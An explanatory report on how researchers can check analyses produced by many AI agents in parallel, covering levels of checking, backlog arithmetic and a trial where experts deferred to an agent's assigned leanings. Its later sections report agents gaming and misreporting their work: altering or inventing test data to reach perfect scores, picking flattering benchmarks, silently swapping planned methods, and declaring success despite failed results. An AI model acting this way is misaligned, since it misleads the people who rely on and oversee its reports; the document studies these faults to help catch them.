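# Checking AI-generated research when many analyses run in parallel

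## What does it mean to run many AI analyses at once, and what is there to check?

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code and using other tools, without a person dictating each step. Researchers now give agents whole pieces of research. They supply a dataset and a question, and some hours later the agent returns a written report with numbers, charts and a conclusion. Starting another agent takes about as much effort as typing another request, so one person can run dozens at once. Checking whether the reports are right is a separate and usually slower job, and people mean quite different things when they say they have checked them.

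### One analysis, from question to report

An agent, unlike an ordinary chatbot, chooses its own next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it chooses the next step within at least one stage of the research. When a scientist asks a model for one function at a time, the scientist is still choosing each step.

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out a complete particle physics analysis from a short request, such as to measure how readily colliding particles produce a Z boson that decays into quarks. The agent first plans which recorded collisions to keep, how to estimate the number of look-alike events, and which sources of error to evaluate. It then writes the code without a template, runs it and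 fixes what breaks. Next, it turns counts of collisions into a measurement with an error range, and finally it drafts a report with figures. Each phase must end with a written document, which other agents review before the next phase begins. A person steps in at one point, the "unblinding", when the finished procedure is first applied to the real data that contain the answer.

Some jobs are much more open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and told it to write a conference paper within six days. The agent had $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, further credit for computing, and access to the web.

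Here, a *run* is one agent, or one team of agents, working on one analysis from start to report. A *claim* is a single statement in the report that can be true or false, such as a number, a comparison or a conclusion. A report can easily contain dozens. An *intermediate result* is a finding, dataset, piece of code or number that other analyses use as an input. For example, in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's whole investigation of how the detector distorts a measurement uses a single set of 200,000 simulated collisions, which is the intermediate result.

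### Three ways of running many

In the simplest arrangement, the analyses run in parallel on separate questions. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), expects scientists to start the working day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight and adjusting the agents' direction. The runs need not be related, but the same person reads them all.

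A researcher can also set many agents on one question. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, generates a batch of candidate programs, scores them and uses the best to produce the next batch. Researchers can also combine results instead of picking the best one. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) ran their system five times on each published study, averaged the five estimates and took a majority vote on the conclusion. Repeated attempts are worth making because agents given identical prompts still take different paths, as Anthropic's engineers found when debugging the system described in *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

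In other systems, agents work in teams and share their findings. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent splits a question among subagents and combines their findings. The system in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) has no lead agent. Its usual team has three agents that propose experiments and six that carry them out, and all nine read and write the same records: a log of every experiment, a discussion forum, the best model so far and a list of dead ends. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) set up AgentRxiv, a server where separate "laboratories" of agents post their reports and retrieve each other's. When agents share findings, one agent's finding can become another's starting point before any person has looked at it.

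### Five levels of checking

This section and later ones use an invented example in which four researchers study how to make language models give fewer false answers. Their agents finish 60 analyses a week, and the four can properly check 20. One of the 60 reports concludes that further training on 5,000 examples of people admitting uncertainty cut a small model's false answers from 18% to 11% on 1,000 test questions, and made the model more honest.

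The most basic check is whether a reported number, such as 11%, appears in the right output file. The folder may also hold results from a trial run or a different test set, and a figure can match one of those by accident. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) argue that a reader should ask which run produced a number, since finding the same value somewhere in the files proves little. They wrote a program that uses no language model and traces numbers to result files using the words around each number. It certified 23% of the claims they evaluated and left the rest for a person to check. A certificate means that the records support the number, but they caution that it does not mean the experiment was sound.

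The next check is whether the code does what the report describes. If the report describes a test on questions that were absent from the training data, somebody has to open the script and see whether it keeps the two sets apart. If 200 of the test questions had slipped into training, the output file would still show 11%, and the first check would pass. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page from Harvard, advises researchers to read the code behind a result for this reason. Reading a short script might take an hour or two, and a sprawling one might take days. AI reviewers can do part of the reading. Another option, which Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) explore, is to have an agent write the code again from the paper's description of its methods, without seeing the original. If the new script gives a different number, either the description leaves something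 out or one of the scripts is wrong.

Even if the number and the code are both correct, the design can fail to support the conclusion. The model that scored 18% had no further training, so the improvement might come from extra training on any well-written text rather than from the admissions of uncertainty. Testing this requires a third model, trained for just as long on ordinary examples. To catch this problem, a reader has to ask what else could have produced the result, and readers vary widely in how thoroughly they do that. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. The experts who graded agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues needed days, even though they had already spent months on the same questions.

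A fourth check is replication, which means testing the claim again to see whether the result recurs. In the example, one of the four researchers writes 1,000 new questions and a new scoring script, retrains the model and looks for a similar drop. An agent could do most of this for about the price of the first run. Replication costs far more when the evidence comes from people or living cells. *Conjecture Machines* points out that cell lines need time to grow, however fast the analysis is. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers retested 274 published claims, with samples large enough that most of the tests would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size, and sent each plan through peer review before starting. They also had to decide what counts as the same test. If a political study from 2009 showed its American participants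 President Obama, a repeat today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the new participants' country. No replication is exact, and the choice depends on which features of the original study the claim is supposed to rest on.

The highest level of checking concerns what a result means. For example, the retrained model may answer "I don't know" far more often, including to questions it used to get right. False answers would then fall in every replication, but "honest" would still be the wrong word for the model. An agent can help by counting the refusals, but physicists who work with agents have so far kept for themselves the decision about what such results imply. In the division of labour that Gao, Jiang and colleagues set out, the agent organises results and drafts descriptions, while people select the claims and assess what the controls mean physically. Moreno and colleagues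 delegate far more, but still want domain experts to check and understand any output before it counts as a scientific result. There is no standard amount of work for this level, and a field can argue for years over what a solid finding means.

### Re-execution, replication and review

Researchers use "reproduced", "replicated" and "reviewed" loosely, so a report that an analysis "has been checked" can mean several things. Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) uses "reproducibility" for the same analysis of the same data, "robustness" for a different but justifiable analysis of the same data, and "replicability" for independent data. In this report, *re-execution* means reproducibility in its strictest form, running the same code on the same data to see whether it produces the same numbers. *Replication* means testing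 a result with new data or with independently written code, because either can expose a mistake in the original script that re-execution cannot. *Review* is a reader's judgement of the work, made with access to the code and data or, in *text-only review*, with only the written report.

Re-execution means running the saved script again with the same data and settings, including the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Asking the agent again starts a new run, which may take different steps.

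When the original code and data are available, AI can now greatly reduce the work of reproducing a study. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites an earlier effort that needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) applied an AI-assisted workflow to a sample of 384 political science studies and fully reproduced 237 of the 251 that had accessible materials. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's agent Claude Code, which got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and every task right for 78% of the papers. Nearly all of those tasks came from materials that people had already run successfully, so the figures describe what an agent can do with working code and data. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), which covers three case studies from networking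 and other fields, reports about $34 in model fees and roughly four to six times less researcher effort. The agent worked alone when a formal workflow system linked the steps, but needed an expert's help when the steps were in loose scripts.

Independent re-analysis is harder to automate, or at least its results are harder to interpret. Holtdirk and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 507 analysts took several years to cover 100 studies. Their own system was given the data and one claim from each of 180 studies, and it produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of those but came within a narrow margin of the original effect size in only 24%. Human analysts' results also vary widely when they choose their own methods, so a mismatch is a reason to look closer but doesn't show which of the two analyses is wrong.

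Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a result will pass the next, mostly because each check leaves something fixed, and an error in the fixed part survives. Re-execution keeps the script, so a script that mixes training and test questions produces the same inflated 11% every time. Writing new code for the old data keeps the sample, along with any fluke in it. Collecting new data with the old design still leaves out the missing comparison. A reviewer who sees only the text may spot the missing comparison at once but can't verify the 11%. A result that fails one check may also pass others. If the file has 12% and the agent wrote 11%, the report is wrong, but the finding probably still holds.

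There is some evidence of this outside AI. SCORE, a programme that evaluated, by the Center for Open Science's count, 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, tested samples of them for reproducibility, robustness and replicability. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports correlations between the three measures of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation and 0 is none. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because the researchers chose claims for robustness testing partly based on whether they had reproduced. Among disciplines, education had the highest estimated replication rate, 0.63, and the lowest reproduction rate, 0.25. Economics had the lowest replication rate, 0.43, and nearly the highest reproduction rate, 0.70. These rates come from small samples and have wide ranges,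 but a group that relied on re-execution alone would have ranked the two fields in the wrong order for replication.

### What the four researchers can afford

The invented group counts an analysis as properly checked when one of the four has taken it through the first three levels, which takes about half a day.

| Check | A person's time per analysis (invented) | What software or agents can take over |
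|---|---|---|
| The number matches the right output file | 15 minutes | Most of it, if every run keeps its files in order |
| The code does what the report describes | 1¾ hours | Part of the reading; rewriting the code for comparison |
| The design supports the conclusion | 2 hours | A first list of objections |
| The result recurs in a replication | 2 days or more | Most of it for purely computational work, little where people or cells supply the data |
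| The result means what the report claims | No fixed limit | Follow-up tests that inform the judgement |

In a typical week, the agents run 60 analyses. Of these, 30 answer separate questions, 20 are attempts at a single question, and 10 come from a team of agents that read one another's results. The four people spend half their working week on checking, ten person-days in all. Each check takes half a day, so they can check 20 analyses. They replicate only the few results on which a publication or a large experiment depends. The other 40 analyses join a *backlog* of finished, unchecked work, and the agents start 60 more on Monday.

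## Why can researchers not simply check everything themselves?

Agents finish analyses faster than researchers can check them. The checks are also often less independent than they appear, because the person checking an analysis has worked through it with the agent and accepted some of its arguments. More staff or better tools would ease the shortage of time, but they wouldn't make anyone's judgment more independent.

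### How the backlog grows

The hypothetical group finishes 60 analyses a week but checks only 20, so it has a backlog of 400 after ten weeks. If it then switched off its agents and kept checking at the same pace, it would need another 20 weeks to catch up.

More generally, if agents finish *a* analyses a week and people check *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*) × *t*, and clearing it takes (*a*/*c* − 1) × *t* weeks. Here *a*/*c* is 3, so each week of running the agents creates two extra weeks of checking. This delay depends on the ratio of runs to checks, not the size of the group, so a laboratory of 40 people with ten times as many of both would be just as many weeks behind.

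| Invented group | Finished per week | Checked per week | Unchecked after ten weeks | Weeks needed to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 60 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Agents work twice as fast | 120 | 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| People check twice as fast | 60 | 40 | 200 | 5 |
| Both | 120 | 40 | 800 | 20 |
| People check three times as fast | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Faster agents make the problem worse because they produce more analyses to check without speeding up the checking. When checking is faster, fewer analyses pile up and the group clears the pile more quickly. Because of both effects, doubling the checking speed cuts the clearing time to a quarter.

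The table makes faster agents look better than they are, because it leaves out any time the checkers spend running them. In practice, somebody has to write the requests, answer the agents' questions and restart failed runs. If that takes ten minutes per analysis, going from 60 to 120 analyses a week adds ten hours of work for the group. If those hours come out of the 80 that the four people spend on checking, they would check 17 or 18 analyses a week instead of 20.

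Automating the easiest step, matching numbers to output files, barely helps because it accounts for only 15 minutes of each four-hour check. If software did all the matching, the group could check 21 analyses a week. If agents also halved the time people spend reading code, the group could check about 28. To check all 60, it would have to cut each check to 80 minutes, but just judging whether the design supports the conclusion takes two hours.

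Hiring has a similar problem. Checking 60 analyses a week would take twelve people on the same half-time arrangement, so the group would need eight more. But each current member starts 15 analyses a week and checks five. If the new people do the same, the group will still start three analyses for every one it checks, and the number left unchecked each week will triple.

Researchers don't need to check all 60 analyses, because twenty of them are attempts at a single question and many of the others will turn out to be dead ends. The backlog that matters is probably much smaller than 400. But calling an analysis a dead end means believing its result, and a bug can hide a real effect as easily as it can create a false one. A group that discards analyses after a glance at their reports is therefore relying on unchecked work too. A group could also cap the number of unfinished analyses, which lowers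 *a* instead of raising *c*.

### Attention at a company full of agents

The invented numbers are not extreme. Anthropic makes the Claude models and also uses them heavily, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect on the company's workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. This excludes agents that run without anyone directing them. The study drew on usage logs, output measures, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and 17 long interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

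Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read what their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the estimates by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications; 26 in legal, policy and trust; 43 in finance and accounting; and 424 in engineering and research. The finance estimate is slightly more than a working week, and the engineering estimate is about two and a half times the 168 hours in a full week. At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours comes to more than six million words, so each engineer would need ten or eleven full-time readers to get through it all.

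Checking could take less or more time than the estimated 424 hours. Agents produce a lot of text that nobody needs to read in full, such as routine code and remarks about what they are about to try. But the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and checking is much slower than reading. It took the experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues days. Even so, the estimate shows that a technical team at this company can't require a person to read everything, whereas a marketing team perhaps still could.

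Agents could produce more than they do. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Some of these pauses are when a person looks at the work, so letting agents carry on without asking would remove a check while also adding results to the queue faster. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. For research, there is good reason to doubt that it does, because an idle agent does little harm compared with a wrong result that somebody uses.

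Employees have responded partly with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work makes up 22% of employees' interactive sessions, up from 10%. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts requests from other agents, performance reviews for agents, and having one agent review another's output. Sorting matters because agents are bad at conveying urgency, and one engineer compared them to children who announce an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger with equal alarm.

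Whether work on improving the checking process shortens the queue of unchecked analyses depends on what that work replaces. A tool that picks out the five analyses most in need of checking could be worth far more than the hours spent building it. But the people building it would otherwise spend those hours checking analyses, and the tool itself also needs to be checked.

An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff suggests that much of the time agents save does not go into checking. Employees reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. They also reported that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks that nobody would have done otherwise, such as exploratory work that was too expensive to do by hand. This exploratory work is valuable, but it also adds to the backlog of results to check.

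A longer-term worry is who will do the checking. The junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, while hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start out as juniors. If employers stop hiring juniors, they will eventually run out of people with the experience to judge an agent's work.

The study has obvious weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic sells the agents it describes, and outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing in the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The study measures the volume of output, such as code changes, sales and contracts, but not whether the output was correct. It covers salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and it doesn't count the errors that slipped through. The hours and reading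 times are still hard to dismiss, because they come from a company with a strong commercial reason to play the problem down. However, they describe one of the world's heaviest users of agents, and a typical university group is nowhere near a ratio of six to one.

### Better agents still need checking

The problem would only partly go away if agents made fewer mistakes. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compares agents with ordinary chatbots at writing code for statistical analysis in economics. It separates loud failures, where the script crashes or leaves out a result, from silent ones, where the script runs but returns a wrong value. Agents removed almost all the loud failures but only about half the silent ones.

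Suppose a chatbot writes 100 scripts, of which 20 crash and 20 return a wrong value. An agent writes the same 100, and none crash but ten return a wrong value. The agent is plainly better, with ten failures instead of 40. But crashes are obvious without checking, so a researcher using the chatbot only has to examine the 80 scripts that run, a quarter of which are wrong. With the agent, the researcher has to examine all 100 to find ten wrong ones, which means more reading and fewer mistakes found per hour. People find it hard to stay attentive under those conditions, and a long run of clean results makes skipping the next check feel reasonable.

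Galiani and colleagues estimate that each additional correct answer from using an agent costs between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model. At those prices, researchers will not and should not go back to chatbots to make checking easier. But the low price does not reduce the time a reader needs to check the work.

### More projects but no more papers

If checking and other late stages limit research output, giving researchers AI agents should raise the number of projects they start more than the number they finish. A randomised trial found this pattern, though the pattern has several possible explanations.

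Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. It surveyed them and a control group over six months. The 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

The trial can't establish that the missing papers were waiting for their analyses to be checked, because the reported outcomes are projects and papers, not hours of checking or results awaiting it. Six months is short for a social science project, and many that began in the spring would have been unfinished in the autumn anyway. Co-authors, slow data providers and the writing itself also delay papers. The two groups also did not differ greatly in their use of AI, with 42% of the group with free access using it for analysis,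 against 35% of the control group.

Among researchers given access to the agent, 39% used AI for robustness checks, against 28% of the control group. That gap of 11 percentage points is wider than the gaps for data cleaning (9 points) and analysis (7 points). Some researchers evidently used the agent to test results as well as to produce them. But the 28% excludes members of the control group who did the same checks only by hand, so it is unclear whether the agents led to more checking overall or only changed who did it.

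An earlier survey by the same team gave a rosier picture than the trial. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Those who already used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in their discipline and at their career stage, but had submitted no more to journals. The team warned that early adopters might have been more productive to begin with. That warning was probably right, because the trial assigned access at random and found no rise in papers posted. The team also suggested that agents might be better at starting a project than at the final stage before submission. That stage includes a lot of checking, along with other work.

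### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Even if the four researchers had time to check every analysis, they would still have to bring their own judgment to each one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested whether experts really make those decisions.

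The study recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to help a fictional farming cooperative's board decide whether to expand or close its paid advisory service for members. According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), about 40% of the members had enrolled, and the board wanted productivity to rise by roughly 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

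The participants therefore had to make four analytical decisions before reaching a recommendation. A competent analyst could defend either option in each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels, adjusting for known differences |
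| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | Close it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions. Because the agent's leaning was random, it was unrelated to what a participant already preferred. Without any influence from the agent, the participant's choice would have matched that leaning about half the time.

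Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 points, and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for the four analytical decisions to predict whether each person would recommend expansion or closure. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. For example, suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but also raises costs, so that yield per unit of cost rises by 1%. With a threshold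 of 3%, the choice of measure settles the recommendation before anyone discusses it.

When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated points that the agent had made, some of them almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A German article, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), notes that nobody suspected that the agent's position had been fixed beforehand, and that people who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

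KIberblick also reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

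KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal people see to pull their later judgments towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Experience seems to offer limited protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts a study in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents relied on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

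### Why 86% is not an error rate

The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues measured deference, or how far the agent's preference determined the person's choice. The researchers deliberately chose four decisions in which neither option was wrong, so the 86% figure is not the rate at which experts accept an agent's mistakes. A participant who followed the agent throughout could have produced a respectable analysis. Most earlier research on overreliance uses tasks with a known right answer, which lets researchers count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

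The analysts may have been sensible to defer to the agent. They had about an hour, the subject was new to them, and the agent gave honest reasons. If a colleague makes a sound case for weighting farms equally, and the alternative is no better, you can reasonably agree and save the effort for something that matters. People often do this at work, and it would be hard to work together if nobody did.

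This reply defends the participants, but not the use of their approval as a check. A second opinion is useful because it might differ from the first. The agent argued just as readily for whichever side the coin toss had picked, and participants mostly agreed, so their agreement is weak evidence of which option they would have chosen alone. If the four members of the invented group each chose between two options at random, all four would choose the agent's preferred option about 6% of the time, compared with about 55% if each followed the agent 86% of the time. An outsider would see a consensus of four experts, even though all four might only be following the agent.

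An ordinary review would not catch the problem either. KIberblick points out that the decisions contain no errors for a reviewer to find. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, a data scientist's commentary on the trial, similarly notes that the code and calculations can all be correct while the conclusion rests on choices that the author barely considered.

Deference can lead to error where a right answer exists, though the evidence for this comes from medicine. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used the tool. The software is older and the task very different, so the size of the effect tells us little about coding agents. But the result suggests that even highly skilled experts do not always override a bad suggestion.

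The trial has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from adjusting the plan to fit the results, and registering late weakens that safeguard. Such adjustments are very unlikely to explain a 72-point difference, but the borderline results and the 82% prediction, which was never in the plan, deserve more suspicion. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and a little under a third of the participants had two years' experience or less. Analysts working on their own data, in a field they have known for a decade, might well push back more.

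The most important limit is that the agent in the trial was told to take a side, which ordinary agents are not. An ordinary agent probably still has preferences, because in a comparison without assigned leanings the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial assigned leanings by coin flip, which spread the agent's influence evenly over both options, but an ordinary agent's preferences would push everyone who uses it in the same direction. A hundred research groups could all be nudged towards the same definition of productivity, each believing it had chosen that definition independently.

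### Expecting something before the result arrives

Agents also let researchers skip work that used to prepare them to check results. When an analysis took two weeks to build, a researcher had to know that the method existed, learn roughly how it worked, and decide whether it suited the question. By the time the result came out, she had some idea of what it should look like and would notice a strange number. An agent can propose a method she has never heard of and run it as soon as she agrees, so she may not know what result to expect.

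Engineers call this outrunning your headlights, like a driver who needs more distance to stop than she can see ahead. For the invented group, the danger lies mostly in the third and fifth levels of checking, which concern the design and the meaning of a result. For the report claiming that further training made the model more honest, somebody had to decide whether "I don't know" counts as a false answer, a correct one or neither. If the agent decided, and the researcher first learned of the question from the agent's explanation, the researcher may spend two hours on the design and end up with only a better-informed version of the agent's view.

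Researchers misused statistics long before agents existed, often with methods they had spent years learning, and the effort of running an analysis also stopped them from trying many good ideas. The comparison with the past still suggests an easy habit for researchers, which is to write down what result they expect and why before starting the agent. For judgment calls, KIberblick similarly recommends noting your own leaning before writing the prompt, asking for the best argument on the other side, and recording which alternatives you examined. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the expert's view first, or argue for each option in turn. These proposals are plausible, but the trial did not test any of them.

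Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how other choices would change its conclusion. Four decisions with two options each give 16 versions of the farming analysis, and an agent could run them all for very little money. If 15 of the 16 pass the board's threshold, the choices hardly matter and the analyst can say so. If eight do, the board has to decide what it means by productivity, which more checking can't settle. Either way, someone has to read 16 estimates instead of one.

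## What can be wrong with an AI-run analysis that its report does not show?

In the farming trial, both options in each decision were defensible. An agent's analysis can also contain plain faults, many of which the report doesn't show. The report gives a method, a number and a conclusion, but it may omit which data the script loaded, how many versions the agent tried, or that the agent replaced the planned method halfway through.

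Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured several of these faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research task from idea to finished paper. They invented a task because a model might have seen any public dataset during training. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (say, exactly three triangles, with a red shape in fourth place) decided whether the correct label was "accept" or "reject". The systems had to develop a program that learned the rule from examples. Both systems ran on models that are now old, so the percentages below describe the agents of 2025, but several of the mechanisms appear again in 2026.

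### Test data that is not what it seems

A test cannot show whether a model handles new cases if the answers have leaked into its training data. Suppose this happened with 200 of the 1,000 test questions in the invented group's honesty study. A model that memorised those 200 answers and learned nothing else would be no more honest, but its rate of false answers would fall from 18% to 14.4%, which is about half of the reported improvement.

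To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Nobody can predict a random flip, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the test labels had leaked to the system while it worked.

Neither system looked at the answers in 20 runs each, but The AI Scientist v2 still reported scores of 100% in three runs and 97% in a fourth. The code showed that in five of its runs, the system had used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, which explained the high scores. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping. It didn't mention the change in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out too. Someone reading only the paper would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect that the test had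 been changed.

The flipped labels can expose only large leaks. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 programs scored below 60%, so a modest leak could have raised their scores without bringing them close to the ceiling.

### Convenient benchmarks and metrics

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare methods. Choosing easy benchmarks makes a method look better, even when every number in the report is correct. Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets, graded from easy to hard but labelled with random codes, and asked it to pick four. Each dataset came with a made-up score for the best earlier method, which was higher for the easier datasets.

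When those scores were visible, The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when they were not. Agent Laboratory took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were, in 82% of the runs where it chose any. That is a poor way to choose a test, though it doesn't favour the system's own method.

An AI system can also make its results look better through its choice of metric, the formula that turns results into a score. The researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure gave a lower score than the other. A system that favoured flattering results would report only the higher score.

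Agent Laboratory's choice of measure mostly followed the order in the instructions. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure gave the less favourable result. When they listed the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss, the error on the training examples. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but an arbitrary choice of metric can still produce a misleading conclusion.

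In the honesty study, whether the rate of false answers fell can depend on the metric. As a share of all 1,000 questions, false answers fell from 18% (180) to 11% (110) after retraining. But if the original model attempted every question and the retrained model refused 400, false answers stayed at about 18% of the questions attempted.

### Keeping the attempt with the best test score

An agent may build several versions of a model in a single run and report only one. The usual safeguard is to choose between them on separate validation data and use the test set only once, at the end. If the agent instead picks the version with the highest test score, that score tends to be too high, because the version was chosen partly for its luck on those particular questions.

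Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects. Each project's candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores, which would not have changed the choices of a system that ignored them. After the reversal, the candidate with the weakest training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked that candidate before, but now picked it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

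A sensible researcher might also distrust a model that did well in training and badly on the test. The harm comes from then reporting the winner's test score as if it had played no part in the choice. In both systems, the component that picks the winner has access to the test results, so developers could remove much of the problem by withholding them. Choosing the best of many separate runs creates the same problem on a larger scale.

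### A simpler method than the one in the plan

Agents also change the experiment when the planned one proves hard. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the ideas and plans, and Claude Code ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

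All three failed projects had what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift. One was meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a planner that searches possible sequences of actions. Training hit time limits after 1% of its steps. The agent then rewrote the script around a simpler, standard method and justified the change as more efficient and in keeping with current research. In another project, an error in rebuilding an earlier method led the agent to make a series of simplifications, and it never fixed the error.

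An AI-written report can describe an experiment that never took place, partly because a coding agent can treat slow training as a bug. Each repair gets the program running again but can take it further from the plan. If the agent later writes its methods section from the original plan, the report won't match what was run. A person can catch this by comparing the code with the plan, if somebody wrote down the plan before the run.

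Trehan and Chopra list five other recurring failures:

- falling back on popular tools and formats from the training data, even against instructions
- losing track of earlier decisions in a long project
- declaring success despite obvious problems
- knowing too little about the specific field
- showing poor judgment about experimental design

Several faults can spoil a comparison without changing how the report reads. In one AI research system, the coding agent sometimes made up its own training settings instead of looking up the planned ones, so two models could differ in more ways than the report described. It ran one experiment with a single random seed, so there was no way to tell an improvement from a lucky start. The system also went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, performed 95% below its established level, so beating it would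 show almost nothing about the new method.

These observations come from four projects, and Trehan and Chopra did not count how often each failure occurred. Their list is more useful for knowing which failures to look for than for estimating how common they are.

### Success in the report, failure in the log

Trehan and Chopra found that their agents repeatedly reported success when the results had clearly failed. They traced this to the evaluating agent, which read the summaries written during the experiment instead of the raw logs, so optimistic summaries led to optimistic evaluations. Even in the project that led to the accepted paper, nobody flagged some degenerate output until a person stepped in.

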